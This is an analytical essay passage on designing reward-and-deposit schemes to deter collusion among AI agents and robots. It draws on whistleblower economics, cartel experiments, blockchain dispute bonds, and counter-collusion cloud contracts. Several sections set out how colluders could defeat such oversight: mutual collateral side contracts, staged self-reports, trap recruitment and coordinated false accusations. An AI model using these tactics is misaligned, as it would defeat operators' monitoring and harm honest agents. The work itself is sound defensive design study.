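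Mild leniency can also help colluders. In a model by Buccirossi and Spagnolo, one party to a corrupt deal does its part first, then threatens to report the other if it doesn't follow through. Leniency makes the threat believable because the party that reports is punished only lightly. The left robot arm in the earlier experiment could have used this method by paying the car in advance and threatening to report it if it didn't block the other arm. A large enough reward for reporting would prevent this, since the car would expect the left arm to report it even if it did block the other arm.

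### A laboratory test

Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008), in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, ran an experiment on cartels with 390 people in Stockholm and Rome. Each person played a firm with one competitor, and both firms chose a price from 0 to 12 in every period. Each player earned 100 points if both charged the competitive price of 3, and 180 if both charged 9, the best joint price. If one cut its price to 7 while the other charged 9, the first earned 296 and the other earned 20. Two players formed a cartel by agreeing to discuss prices. After each period, each pair had an 85% chance of staying together.

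The main comparison covered four sets of rules. One had no enforcement. Under the other three, a cartel had a 10% chance of being detected each period, in which case each member was fined 200, and members could also report the cartel. With fines only, a member who reported still paid the fine. With leniency, a sole reporter paid nothing. With rewards, a sole reporter paid nothing and received the 200 that the partner paid.

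| | No enforcement | Fines only | Leniency | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a pair without a cartel formed one | 72% | 32% | 18% | 22% |
| Share of periods with a cartel | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Chance per period that a member reported the cartel | – | 9% | 51% | 94% |
| Average price | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

Rewards produced the lowest prices, although the average was still above the competitive price of 3. Members reported 118 of the 120 cartels in the first period. Another lasted one period longer, and one pair colluded until their match ended.

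The reward was not large enough to explain this by itself. By the game's figures, a player who always charged 9 alongside a loyal partner could expect about 1,067 points from a match after fines, compared with about 1,063 for one who cut the price, reported, and then competed. Bigoni and colleagues confirm that collusion at the best joint price could be an equilibrium under all four sets of rules, but almost nobody under the reward rules trusted a partner enough to try it. Deposits well below the 3,100 in the repeated example might therefore deter collusion among people.

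There are reasons for caution. Only 48 of the 390 people played with rewards. An earlier single-round experiment by Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten found that rewards added no deterrence. Spagnolo, a co-author of the newer study, says in his survey that he has strong views on the subject.

The most important difference from AI agents may be that the players could exchange only proposed prices, so they could not make promises, threaten each other or agree to share a reward. Bigoni and colleagues accept that freer communication might change the results, and agents built on language models can usually discuss anything.

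### Reports that come late

A colluder could take the profit from collusion and report it afterwards. In the example, it would make 500 from colluding and another 600 from reporting. Liu and colleagues prevent this by paying nothing for a report that arrives after the collusion has begun to damage the system.

The cut-off gives colluders a reason to report early, but once it passes, the reward no longer threatens the group. If a late report still costs every member its deposit, the group is in much the same position as the players who faced only fines. Those players used reports to deter their partners from undercutting the agreed price. When a partner did undercut it, they reported the cartel in 29% of cases, although reporting cost them 200 points. The threat of such reports helped hold the cartels together. In the Rome sessions, cartel prices averaged 5.0 when players could make these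 reports and 3.6 when they couldn't.

The manager also has to decide when the damage began. That may be difficult, since Liu and colleagues themselves argue that the effects of collusion between physical agents appear gradually.

Idowu and colleagues recommend a reward that shrinks with delay. The system could also remove the benefit of waiting by deducting the reporter's profit from the collusion so far. An agent that had made 200 would then receive 400 instead of 600. Agents would still have some reason to report throughout the collusion, but only if the system can measure their profit.

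### Recruiting colluders in order to report them

In Bigoni and colleagues' experiment, people tried to form cartels more often with rewards than with leniency, in 48% of opportunities compared with 38%. Most of them did so to trap the partner, agreeing on a high price, then undercutting it and reporting the cartel in the same period. But pairs formed cartels that kept prices high for at least one period less often with rewards, at a rate of 1.7% compared with 5.3% with leniency.

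Liu and colleagues' rule creates the same temptation. Any deposit that meets their bound makes the reward for reporting at least as large as the profit from collusion, which is larger than the profit from honest work. Reporting a conspiracy is therefore more profitable than working honestly. With a deposit of 600, an agent that talked four others into a plan and then reported it would net 2,400, or 60 times the honest profit of 40. A dedicated whistleblower agent like the one Idowu and colleagues suggest would have even more reason to set traps if reports were its only source of income.

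If every agent were fully rational, traps would do little harm and some good, because each agent would suspect any offer to collude and refuse it. But a language model may accept a bad offer, and its operator then loses a deposit over a plan that would not have existed without the recruiter. In the example, posting the 600 deposit already costs an honest operator 18. If its agent has more than about a 3.7% chance of falling into a trap, that 18 plus the expected loss of the deposit exceeds the 40 the operator makes from honest work, and the operator will stay out.

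One remedy is to refuse the reward to whoever started the plan. American leniency policy excludes the instigator of a cartel from amnesty, while the European Union dropped that exclusion in 2002. When Bigoni and colleagues tried the exclusion in one session, deterrence stayed about the same and prices rose. The rule works worst in a two-member cartel, where it leaves only one member with a reason to report. It is also hard to combine with the anonymity that Liu and colleagues promise, because a manager that doesn't know who reported can't check whether the reporter was the instigator.

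Another remedy is to pay the same reward whatever the size of the group. A flat reward of 550 would exceed 500, the most any colluder in the one-round example could make. A recruiter would then gain nothing by trapping four agents instead of one. With five colluders, 1,850 would be left over to compensate the agents they harmed. The flat reward still pays far more than honest work, so recruiters would still have a motive to set traps, though smaller ones.

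Colluders could also stage a report against themselves. Because the reporter gains exactly what its partners lose, the group could share the money afterwards and be no worse off. Bigoni and colleagues discuss a version in which partners take turns to report, though no pair in their experiment did so. The standard solution is to keep the reward well below the total the others forfeit.

How far the reward must be below the deposit depends on when the manager steps in. If it stops the plan at once, a small difference is enough. If it lets two colluders finish, they make 920 more together than they would by honest work, so the deposit must exceed the reward by at least that much. With a reward of 500, the deposit would have to be at least 1,420. Posting that would cost an honest operator about 43, more than the 40 it earns, so in this example the manager has to stop the plan early.

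Liu and colleagues include a feature that is meant to stop duplicate reports but would also limit repeated traps. Each report carries a tag computed from the reporter's secret key, and the manager rejects any tag it has seen before. Because the same key always produces the same tag, the design, read literally, allows an agent only one report per key. A recruiter would therefore have to register again after each success, and an honest agent that had reported one cartel would be unable to report a second with the same key.

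## The reporting deposit and false accusations

If a rule pays 4,000 for exposing four colluders, an agent can also collect 4,000 by convincingly accusing four honest agents. The reporting deposit has to make false reports unprofitable on average without deterring truthful ones.

### When lying loses money

Suppose an agent invents an accusation. With probability ε the adjudicator accepts it and the agent receives the reward, R. Otherwise the agent loses its reporting deposit, D_r. Lying loses money on average if

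εR < (1 − ε)D_r.

If R = 4,000 and ε = 0.05, the deposit must exceed 200/0.95, or about 211.

Liu and colleagues set D_r equal to D_h and pay one honesty deposit for each agent named. An agent that falsely accuses m others can therefore win mD_h and lose D_h. With those amounts in the condition, D_h cancels and leaves

ε < 1/(m + 1).

| Innocent agents named | Lying loses money only if ε is below |
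|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |

The size of D_h does not affect whether false reports are profitable, because the reward grows as fast as the penalty. Liu and colleagues argue instead that false reports cannot be profitable because D_h is "sufficiently large". Above the limit, a larger deposit increases the expected gain from a false report. If an agent names four others and ε is 25%, it expects to gain 250 when D_h is 1,000 and 2,500 when D_h is 10,000.

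Naming more agents could also lower ε, since the adjudicator would have to be wrong about all of them, though this depends on the evidence. Four robots are unlikely to all behave suspiciously by chance, but one forged message log could implicate all four.

The simulations in the same paper don't settle the matter. In one set of runs, a genuine whistleblower and two false accusers each filed a report, and the manager accepted one of the three regardless of collusion type or group size. False accusers earned about 6,000 and honest agents 7,000, a difference equal to the reporting deposit of 1,000. In these runs ε seems to have been zero, in which case any deposit would have made lying unprofitable.

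Liu and colleagues also write in one passage that a reporter whose report fails forfeits its honesty deposit, but elsewhere they say it forfeits its reporting deposit. Taking both deposits would raise the limit for four accused agents from 20% to 33%. But reports are anonymous, so the manager wouldn't know whose honesty deposit to take.

A better fix is to make the reporting deposit rise with the number of agents named. If D_r = mD_h, the reward and the deposit are equal, and lying loses money whenever ε is below 50%, however many agents the report names. This would fit the existing protocol, because the reporter already states the number of colluders before the manager sets up the contract that holds the deposit. A flat reward would also work. With the earlier example's reward of 550 and deposit of 600, the limit on ε would be about 52% for a report of any size.

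### When telling the truth pays

A truthful reporter can lose its deposit too, because the adjudicator accepts a true report only with probability a. Let v be what the agent would earn by keeping quiet. For a colluder, v is mainly its share of the profit from collusion, and for an innocent witness it may be zero. If reporting means giving up v whatever the verdict, a truthful agent reports only if

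aR − (1 − a)D_r > v,

which means that D_r must be less than (aR − v)/(1 − a).

With a reward of 4,000, v = 1,000 and an adjudicator that accepts 5% of false reports and 80% of true ones, the deposit can be anywhere from about 211 to 11,000. If the adjudicator accepts only 30% of true reports, the upper limit falls to about 286. The inputs are invented, and the table varies them.

| Case | Smallest D_r that deters lying | Largest D_r a truthful reporter will risk |
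|---|---|---|
| a = 0.8 | 211 | 11,000 |
| a = 0.3 | 211 | 286 |
| a = 0.3, and the reporter is a witness with v = 0 | 211 | 1,714 |
| a = 0.3, and R rises to 8,000 | 421 | 2,000 |
| a = 0.3, and ε rises to 0.07 | 301 | 286 |

In the last case no deposit works. A rise of two percentage points in the false acceptance rate is enough to close the window.

The repair suggested above can therefore set the deposit too high. If the 4,000 reward comes from four honesty deposits of 1,000, a reporting deposit of 4,000 works when a = 0.8 but deters truthful colluders from reporting when a = 0.3. The 1,000 deposit that Liu and colleagues would require has the same effects. The deposit should still rise in proportion to the reward, but it can be a much smaller share. A deposit of 6% of the reward, or 240, works for both values of a, but it leaves little margin for error because lying becomes profitable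 once ε passes about 5.7%.

For any deposit to work, the reward itself must be large enough. The two limits leave a gap between them only if

R > (1 − ε)v / (a − ε).

The reward must exceed 1,267 when a = 0.8 and 3,800 when a = 0.3. The scheme depends on the difference between the rates at which the adjudicator accepts true and false reports, just as the honesty deposit depends on the difference between p and q. If the two acceptance rates are equal, no combination of reward and deposit can attract truthful reports from colluders while deterring false ones from other agents.

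*A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) models whistleblowing in Britain's National Health Service and has the same condition for truthful reporters, with a penalty for failed reports in place of the deposit. In this section's notation, an agent reports only if a exceeds (D_r + v)/(R + D_r). The model also gives a reason not to judge a scheme by the number of reports it attracts. If managers reject every report, reducing the penalty can increase the number of reports without increasing the number validated. A smaller reporting deposit could have the same effect in a system whose adjudicator rejects nearly every report.

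### The theory of rewards and false reports

Economists have studied the same balance in laws that reward employees for exposing fraud. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, model a firm that decides whether to break the law and an employee who sees what it does. The employee can then report the firm, truthfully or not. A conviction earns the employee a reward, and an acquittal brings a sanction. With D_r as the sanction, the employee reports guilty firms and leaves innocent ones alone if

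ε/(1 − ε) < D_r/R < a/(1 − a).

The left term is the odds that a false report succeeds, and the right term is the odds that a true one does. If the sanction is too small relative to the reward, the employee reports every firm. If it is too large, the employee reports none, and every firm breaks the law. Setting the sanction equal to the reward works whenever the court makes each kind of error less than half the time.

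That simple rule is less reliable for colluders, because the employee in the model took no part in the fraud and has no illegal profit to give up. A colluder with v = 1,000 and a possible reward of 4,000 would risk a deposit equal to the reward only if a exceeded 62.5%, rather than 50%.

Buccirossi and colleagues find that the rule also changes with retaliation. If the firm punishes the employee by an amount P whatever the verdict, the reward should exceed the sanction by 2P. With a reward of 4,000 and P = 1,000, the best-balanced deposit is 2,000. A smaller deposit deters liars because retaliation already discourages them, and retaliation leaves truthful reporters with less money to cover a deposit. The anonymity that Liu and colleagues promise should keep P low if it works.

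False reports weaken deterrence only to the extent that they succeed, according to *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), which proposes an office that would reward tips about AI companies. Existing whistleblower offices sift through tens of thousands of unhelpful tips a year, but if false reports often succeeded, firms would expect a fine whether or not they obeyed the law. In Buccirossi and colleagues' model, a guilty firm expects to lose a fraction *a* of the fine. If employees also report innocent firms, and those firms are fined with probability ε, breaking the law raises the chance of a fine by only *a* − ε. At the rates used here, deterrence falls from 80% of the fine to 75%.

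Honest operators could suffer much more, because each agent has many possible accusers. Suppose nine agents in a system of ten all accuse the tenth, which is honest, and each accusation has an independent 5% chance of success. Combined with the 2% error rate assumed earlier, this raises the honest agent's chance of losing its deposit to about 38%. With an honesty deposit of 208, its operator would need a surplus of about 82 to stay in the system, instead of 6.25.

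American agencies that pay for tips about fraud report little trouble with fabricated claims. Buccirossi and colleagues think one reason is that such claims often fail and can lead to prosecution for perjury. They doubt that fines alone could replace this threat, because a whistleblower may be unable to pay a large one. A deposit solves that problem, but it also prevents agents that can't raise the money from reporting.

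### Challenge bonds on blockchains

Some blockchain systems already require a deposit from anyone who disputes a claim. They are called optimistic because they accept a claim unless somebody challenges it within a set time. An optimistic oracle does this for facts about the outside world, such as who won an election. UMA runs one. In an example from its guide, *Setting Custom Bond and Liveness Parameters*, the person who proposes an answer posts a bond of 10,000 USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, and a challenger must match it. The winner gets their own bond back plus half of the loser's, and the remaining 5,000 USDC goes to UMA.

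A challenger in this example risks 10,000 to win 5,000, so a challenge is profitable on average only if its chance of success is above two-thirds. UMA gives the winner only half of the loser's bond. If the winner received all of it, a dishonest proposer about to be caught could challenge its own answer and recover everything. With half, it still loses 5,000. The same reasoning applies to colluders who stage a report against themselves.

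Polymarket, where people bet on future events, uses UMA's oracle to settle its markets. Both sides usually post a $750 bond, and a challenger has two hours to act. If a dispute reaches the final stage, holders of UMA's currency vote on the answer. Polymarket's documentation gives the winner's bonus as half of the loser's bond, which would be $375. Polymarket Guide's *Understanding the Dispute Process* gives $250. That matches UMA's rule for an older version of the oracle, under which UMA first takes a $250 fee and the winner gets half of the rest. With a $250 bonus, a challenger needs to be more than 75% sure of winning to expect a profit.

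Arbitrum requires far larger deposits. It runs a rollup, a system that processes transactions away from the Ethereum blockchain and posts the results there. Anyone can propose a result by depositing 3,600 ETH, Ethereum's currency, and others have about seven days to challenge it. A challenge narrows the disagreement, level by level, to a single step of computation. The levels below the first require deposits of 555 ETH and 79 ETH.

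Arbitrum's designers based the large bond on the harm a false claim could do, since a dispute can delay all withdrawals by a week. In October 2024 users had about $3.4 billion on the system, and at a 5% annual return a week's delay would have cost them about $3.27 million. The large bond, 3,600 ETH, was worth about $9.2 million at the ETH price the designers used. They chose the smaller bonds so that an attacker would have to spend $6.46 for every dollar that defenders spent, even when Ethereum's fees were very high. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 would have required a bond of a million ETH.

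Successful defenders in Arbitrum receive only 1% of the money that attackers forfeit. Arbitrum's designers worried that a bigger prize would make honest parties waste resources racing to make each move. Liu and colleagues pay the first reporter everything the other colluders lose. A small reward can work for Arbitrum because defenders often have their own money on the system and, unlike colluders, don't give up a corrupt profit by coming forward.

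The bonds can be so large because Ethereum can check the disputed step itself. The value of a is therefore close to 1, and an honest challenger risks little beyond having its money tied up for a while. If the adjudicator wrongly rejected one honest challenge in a hundred, an honest challenger posting a 555 ETH bond would lose 5.55 ETH on average. A report about a secret agreement between robots is much harder to verify, so its deposit has to be smaller relative to the reward.

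### Honest mistakes

A reporter can believe an accusation that turns out to be false. For example, a robot that sees two others repeatedly give way to each other might mistake courtesy for collusion. A larger deposit can make such an agent more careful or deter it from reporting, but it can't correct a mistake the agent is unaware of.

Experience with UMA's oracle supports this. A forum post, *Reducing Proposal Disputes Through a Dual-Token Proposal Structure*, attributes most disputes to faulty bots and first-time proposers, some of whom clicked the wrong button. The number of disputes had tripled in a year as the markets grew, though the share of proposals disputed had not risen. The post argues that doubling UMA's $250 fee would recover costs but do little to reduce disputes. Proposers made these mistakes, not challengers, but a bot that misreads a market could as easily mistake innocent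 behavior for collusion.

UMA eventually added a different safeguard, restricting proposals to an approved list after two proposers had lost a combined $32,250 in disputes, according to Polymarket Guide's *Securing the Oracle*. A scheme to deter collusion could similarly suspend an agent's right to report after several failed accusations. This would be hard to do with anonymous reports, though a tag like the one Liu and colleagues use to catch duplicates might help.

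The adjudicator could also return the deposit after an honest mistake. Truemarkets' *Bonds and Slashing* describes a prediction market designed to penalize only clear attempts to obstruct it, not honest disputes. Buccirossi and colleagues analyse a legal version, in which, if the firm is acquitted, the employee who accused it is tried separately for lying.

A separate ruling of this kind can considerably widen the range of workable deposits. Suppose it catches 70% of liars and wrongly condemns 10% of honest reporters whose reports have failed. In the difficult case where a = 0.3, the deposit could then be anywhere from about 301 to 2,857, instead of 211 to 286. The minimum rises because some liars get their deposits back. The maximum rises tenfold because only one in ten honest reporters whose reports fail now loses the deposit. The adjudicator's job becomes harder, since it has to judge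 what the reporter believed as well as what the accused did.

### Reporters without money

An agent in one of these schemes has already locked up an honesty deposit and must put up a second deposit to report anyone, which it may not be able to afford. UMA warns of the same problem with its own bonds, which can become too high for challengers to post. If the reporting deposit rises with the number of agents accused, the largest conspiracies cost the most to report.

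Arbitrum lets many people pool funds for one bond through a contract, without having to trust each other. This works because any contributor can recompute the disputed result and see who is right. Strangers can't check a private deal between three robots this way, and a reporter that sought backers might alert its partners.

A more suitable remedy would be to let the reporter choose a smaller deposit in return for a smaller reward, since only the ratio of the two matters for deterring lies. With ε at 5%, a deposit of just over 100 would be enough to deter false reports for a reward of 1,900. A colluder that would earn 1,000 by keeping quiet would still gain by reporting if the adjudicator accepted more than 55% of true reports. If the adjudicator accepted only 30% (a = 0.3), the colluder would stay silent, so the remedy helps reporters with little money only where the adjudicator is fairly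 accurate.

### Agents that lie together

Two agents can accuse the same victim and support each other's story. Suppose the second account raises a false report's chance of being accepted from 5% to 15%. A reward of 4,000 is then unattractive only if the liars stand to lose at least 706 in total, compared with 211 for a single liar. If each posts a deposit, 353 apiece is enough. If one files the report and the other is a witness with nothing at stake, the reporter has to post the full 706.

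Accomplices can also make their own prediction come true. Two dishonest robots could report that a third will stop in a particular aisle, then block the other routes so that it has to stop there.

A colluder might add an innocent agent's name to a true report to collect another deposit. The false name is more believable because the rest of the report is accurate. The adjudicator could prevent this by ruling on each name separately and taking part of the reporting deposit for each name it rejects. Liu and colleagues let the adjudicator only accept or reject the report as a whole.

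An agent may lie for reasons other than the reward. If the system suspends an accused agent during the investigation, its rivals can take its work even if the accusation fails. If a rival would gain 300 this way, the smallest deposit that deters it from lying rises from 211 to about 526, which is more than a truthful colluder would risk when a = 0.3. It is therefore safer to let accused agents keep working until the adjudicator rules, unless they could do serious damage in the meantime.

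### Who pays for the checks

Someone has to pay for an investigation whether the report is accepted or rejected. In Liu and colleagues' scheme, the manager keeps the reporting deposit when it rejects a report. When it accepts one, the reward uses up the forfeited honesty deposits, leaving nothing to pay for the investigation. The Traitor's contract, a 2017 design for catching collusion between cloud providers, instead ties the reporter's deposit to the fee for resolving the dispute.

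Deterring false reports and covering the cost of investigating them can require very different deposits. If an investigation costs 500 and the reporting deposit is 240, a liar expects to lose money, but each rejected report still costs the system 260. The system could raise the deposit if the window allows, or set aside part of the money colluders forfeit to pay for investigations.

Blockchain systems often rely on outside money for part of the cost. The Arbitrum Foundation refunds the transaction fees that honest defenders pay. Risk Labs, the team behind UMA, refunds the fees of voters who have locked up at least 1,000 UMA tokens, according to UMA's *Voting Gas Rebates*.

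Letting the manager keep the deposits from rejected reports also gives it a reason to reject true ones, since it gains D_r by rejecting a report and breaks even by accepting one. Giving the deposits to the accused would compensate innocent agents for being falsely accused, but it would also reward guilty agents that heard about a report and dropped their plan in time to make the report look false. Sending the deposits to a fund that neither the manager nor the accused controls avoids both problems.

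### Reports of collusion already under way

Rewards stop once collusion causes damage, which keeps colluders from profiting from both the collusion and the report. But because reporting requires a deposit, the cut-off also discourages truthful reports after that point. With R = 0, a truthful reporter gains nothing and expects to lose (1 − a)D_r, so reporting isn't worthwhile however small the deposit is. This also applies to an innocent witness who discovers the plan late, even though it has made no profit from the collusion.

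An agent also has little reason to lie when a report earns no reward, unless it wants to hurt a rival. The system could therefore ask for a much smaller deposit after the cut-off, perhaps just enough to discourage frivolous reports. That would make late reporting cheaper, but a colluder would still have no financial reason to report.

Deducting a late reporter's profit from its reward, as suggested earlier, wouldn't always remove the reason to wait, because evidence can improve as collusion proceeds. Suppose the adjudicator would accept a true report with probability 0.3 at the planning stage and 0.8 once the collusion is visible. A colluder that reports at once, with a deposit of 6% of the 4,000 reward, would make about 1,030 on average. If it first makes 500 from the collusion and then reports for the reduced reward of 3,500, its average total would be about 3,260. The main reason to report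 early would then be the risk that a partner reports first.

The system could reduce this problem by accepting an early warning and letting the reporter submit evidence later. In the protocol of Liu and colleagues, the reporter already sends a timestamped message with the number of colluders before it submits any details. The manager could use the time of that message to decide whether the reporter qualifies for the reward, and still deduct anything the reporter later earns from the collusion. An agent could then report before the damage began without risking its deposit on evidence that didn't yet exist.

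## How colluders can answer with deposits of their own

Colluders can copy the system's method by posting collateral to one another. If a colluder would forfeit enough collateral by reporting the others, the reward for reporting may no longer be worth taking. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017) describes three contracts involving two cloud providers, firms that rent out computing power. The first turns the providers against each other, the second lets them collude anyway, and the third breaks up the collusion again.

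In the problem Dong and colleagues study, a client pays for a computation but can't tell whether the answer is right. A provider, or cloud, can save money by sending back a plausible guess. Cryptographic proofs of correctness typically make the work a thousand to a billion times as costly. The client can instead give the same task to several clouds and compare the answers. Dong and colleagues calculate that firms save 50% to 69% by moving computing to the cloud, so paying three clouds for every task would use up most or all of the saving. With only two clouds, the client won't detect an error if both send the same wrong answer.

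### Turning two clouds against each other

Under the Prisoner's contract, the client pays each cloud w for a correct answer that costs c to compute. Each cloud posts an honesty deposit, d. If the answers match, the client pays both clouds and returns their deposits. If they differ, a trusted referee repeats the computation for a fee, ch. A cloud that sent a wrong answer loses its deposit. If only one cloud cheated, the referee's fee comes out of that deposit and the honest cloud gets the rest as a bonus.

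This example uses the invented figures w = 12, c = 10, ch = 30 and d = 45. The two clouds have agreed on a wrong answer that they could both send. The table shows what one cloud earns.

| | Partner computes honestly | Partner sends the agreed wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Compute honestly | 2 | 17 |
| Send the agreed wrong answer | −45 | 12 |

Both clouds would rather earn 12 by colluding than 2 by working. But each earns even more by computing the right answer while its partner cheats. Honest work is the best choice whatever the partner does, which makes it a dominant strategy, so neither cloud keeps the agreement to collude.

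This works if the bonus, d − ch, is larger than c, the cost of doing the computation. The deposit must therefore be more than c + ch, which is 40 in the example. Dong and colleagues prove that honest work by both clouds is then the only sequential equilibrium, a stricter form of Nash equilibrium that also requires sensible choices at every point where a player might have to act.

The deposit is large for such a small job. The client would simply hire the referee if it cost no more than the two clouds together, so the deposit must always exceed c + 2w. At the wrongful forfeiture rate and capital cost used earlier (q = 0.02 and rT = 0.01), posting 45 would cost an honest cloud 1.35 of its profit of 2. Even with a perfect referee, q wouldn't be zero, because the contract treats an accidental fault like deliberate cheating. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a cloud with many clients would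 need a large cash reserve to cover its deposits.

### Collateral between the colluders

The Prisoner's contract fails if the clouds can make binding promises. Under the Colluder's contract, one cloud, the ringleader, proposes a wrong answer for both to send. Each cloud posts collateral of t, and the ringleader adds a bribe of b for the other cloud, the follower. After the Prisoner's contract settles, the Colluder's contract reads the answers recorded in it. If both clouds sent the agreed answer, they get their collateral back and the follower gets the bribe. If only one did, it takes all the money. If neither did, each gets back what it put in.

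With a bribe of 4, the ringleader earns 8 from successful collusion and the follower earns 16. The bribe must be less than c, since otherwise the ringleader would do at least as well by working honestly. The follower doesn't need a bribe, because colluding without one would earn it 12 instead of 2.

Suppose the collateral is 60. The follower's payoffs are now as follows.

| | Ringleader computes honestly | Ringleader sends the agreed wrong answer |
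|---|---|---|
| Follower computes honestly | 2 | −43 |
| Follower sends the agreed wrong answer | 19 | 16 |

Sending the wrong answer has become the dominant strategy. If the ringleader breaks its promise, its collateral more than makes up for the follower's lost deposit. Dong and colleagues require

t > z + d − b, where z = w − c + d − ch.

Here z, the amount a cloud could earn by betraying its partner under the Prisoner's contract, is 17, so t must exceed 17 + 45 − 4 = 58. The only equilibrium is then for both clouds to collude.

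Collateral above the threshold of 58 removes all doubt about whether the other cloud will collude, but clouds that already trust each other could manage with much less. A ringleader that expects the follower to keep the agreement earns 8 by keeping it too and 13 − t by breaking it, where t is the collateral, so any collateral above 5 gives it reason to keep the agreement. The follower needs even less collateral. Honest work by both clouds is also an equilibrium at that level, but the clouds can talk to each other, and both prefer to collude.

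The client can't stop the colluders by raising the deposit it requires. Each extra unit of d raises the higher threshold by two units and the lower one by one, but colluders get their collateral back when the plan succeeds, while honest clouds bear the cost of the larger deposit on every task. If the client offers a new reward for honesty, the clouds can write a new contract to cancel it. Newcastle University's *Smart Counter-Collusion Contracts for Verifiable Cloud Computing (2/2)* (2017), a plain-language account of the research, calls this "an endless loop". Running the Colluder's contract on Ethereum also cost only about $0.42 at 2017 prices, compared with $0.65 for a Prisoner's contract without a dispute.

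### Reporting without breaking the agreement

The Traitor's contract pays a cloud to report the collusion while appearing to go along with it. The follower waits until the ringleader has signed the Colluder's contract and paid into it. It then tells the client, and the follower and client sign a Traitor's contract. The follower posts a reporting deposit equal to the referee's fee, 30. The client posts w + 2d − ch, or 72, so that the follower can be sure of being paid.

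The follower signs the Colluder's contract only after this. It does the computation properly, then submits the agreed wrong answer under the Prisoner's contract and the right one under the Traitor's contract. The client calls in the referee even though the two clouds' answers match.

The referee finds that both clouds cheated, and both lose 45. The follower gets its 30 back and collects the client's 72. It also did what the Colluder's contract required, so it recovers its collateral and receives the bribe of 4. After the 10 it spent on the computation, its profit is 21.

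| Outcome | Ringleader earns | Follower earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both work honestly | 2 | 2 |
| Both collude and keep quiet | 8 | 16 |
| Both collude and the follower reports | −49 | 21 |

Reporting a proposal to collude earns a cloud over ten times the honest profit. A rational ringleader foresees this, so neither cloud proposes collusion. In the only equilibrium, both clouds work honestly and the referee never has to act.

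The ringleader can't prevent this by offering a bigger bribe or demanding more collateral, because the follower receives both sums whether it reports or not. The follower therefore gains d − c − ch, or 5, by reporting. It gets the 15 left from the ringleader's deposit after the referee's fee, but has to spend 10 on the real computation. Under the rule of Liu and colleagues, by contrast, the reporter receives the other colluders' deposits in full.

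The client also does well. It collects 90 in deposits and pays 30 to the referee and 72 to the follower, so its net cost is 12, the normal price of one correct answer.

A false report loses money. If the referee finds that neither cloud cheated, the reporter's 30 goes to the client to cover the fee. The reporter loses 28 overall, while a cloud that works honestly and doesn't report earns 2. A truthful reporter could lose the same amount by reporting too early, because a ringleader that hadn't yet committed any money could drop the plan and send the correct answer. The follower therefore has to wait for the ringleader to sign before reporting.

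### What the result depends on

The clouds must be separate businesses, just as the warehouse robots must have separate operators. A firm that owned both clouds would make 24 from silent collusion and 4 from honest work, and would lose 28 if one cloud reported the other, so it would collude.

The task must also be repeatable. Dong and colleagues assume that the same input always leads to the same answer, or that the client can supply a fixed seed for any random choices. Many jobs for AI agents can't be repeated this way. Two language models can write different but equally good summaries, and nobody can rerun a morning's traffic in a warehouse aisle to see whether a robot blocked the aisle on purpose. The referee would then have to make a judgment instead of repeating a calculation, but the proof relies on the referee always being right.

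The scheme assumes that no money comes from outside. If a business rival pays each cloud 20 when the client accepts a wrong answer, a silent follower makes 36, and reporting is more profitable only if the deposit exceeds 60. Dong and colleagues suggest raising the deposit to match such payments, but the client would need a good idea of how much a rival might offer. The scheme also assumes that the client is honest and that both clouds are risk-neutral.

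### Contracts written to defeat other contracts

The Colluder's contract belongs to a wider class of attack. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*, use the term "side contract" for a smart contract that an agent deploys to act on its behalf in another game. On a blockchain, anyone can use a side contract to commit in advance to a move, even one they would later regret. If the commitment is believable, it can work as a threat and change what everybody else does. Designers usually check a contract without considering such commitments, because they assume that people can only choose among the moves it offers.

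Landis and Schwartzbach call a game side contract resilient if its equilibrium stays the same when every player can deploy side contracts. They compare two published contracts for buying goods online that do nearly the same job. Under one, a seller can use a side contract to force the buyer to reject a delivery it has received, and the buyer loses its deposit, while the other contract resists this attack.

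Their larger example concerns the fees that Ethereum users offer to get their transactions into the next block (the next batch the blockchain records). One user can deploy a contract that secures a place for almost nothing and pushes most other users into a lottery for the remaining space. The users gain as a group, and the miners who assemble the blocks lose income. The attack works when the most valuable transactions aren't worth much more than the middling ones. Roughgarden had earlier shown that the same fee system resists secret payments between users and miners when blocks are large, but that resistance doesn't protect it against commitments made through contracts.

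An efficient test for this weakness exists for games between two players who can see each other's moves, but the general problem is PSPACE-hard, so a practical test for all large games is very unlikely. The two clouds answer without seeing each other's choices, so the efficient test does not cover even their small game.

Colluding clouds can still punish each other under the Traitor's contract. They could write a new Colluder's contract that destroys both clouds' collateral whenever the client sends matching answers to the referee. The new contract could detect this because the client's contract records the referee's ruling as well as the answers. Dong and colleagues argue that colluders cannot usefully counter the Traitor's contract because, once the referee is involved, a cloud's payoff depends only on whether it cheated, but their argument covers only the payments the client controls.

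With this change, a follower that reports earns 21 minus its collateral, while one that stays silent still earns 16. Collateral of 6 is therefore enough to keep the follower from reporting, and the same amount deters the ringleader. The clouds don't have to prove which one reported, because both pay the penalty. The "endless loop" therefore seems to continue for at least one more round.

Colluders can use side contracts to move their money around or destroy it, but not to protect the group from a loss that the client imposes on all its members. Suppose the client randomly selects matching answers to send to the referee, without waiting for a report. Two clouds that share the gains from collusion equally would each earn 12 if unchecked and lose 45 if checked. Collusion is less profitable than honest work once the client checks more than about 17.5% of tasks, whatever the clouds have promised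 each other.

At that rate, such checks cost the client an average of 5.3 per task on top of the 24 it pays the clouds, which brings the total close to the 30 the referee would charge to do the whole job. A deposit of 200 would reduce the necessary rate to about 5%, but an honest cloud would then need a profit of at least 6 to join, and it makes only 2.

### Hiding the reporter

Liu and colleagues consider colluders that post collateral with a smart contract or an intermediary they trust. They calculate that collateral above (n − 1)D_h cancels the reward for reporting. The group can also use it to repay members who lost their honesty deposits because of the report. In the warehouse example, with three colluding robots and honesty deposits of 100, this threshold is 200. Collateral of 140 is already enough to make silence the better choice, because a robot that keeps quiet also makes 60 from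 the plan.

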